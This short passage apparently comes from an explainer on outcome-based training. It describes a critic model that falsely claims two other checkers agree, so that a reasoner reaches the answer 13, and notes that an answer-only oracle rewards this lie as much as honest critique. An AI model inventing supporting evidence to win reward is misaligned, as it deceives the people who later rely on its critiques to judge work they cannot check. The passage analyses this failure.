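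Even a perfect oracle checks only the answer. If the critic's lie about two other checkers helps the reasoner reach 13, the critic gets the same reward as it would for an honest critique. This doesn't matter to someone who only wants the number of cakes, but it does if people later use the critiques to judge work for which there is no oracle. The critic may still invent other checkers, and the answer it supports may be wrong.
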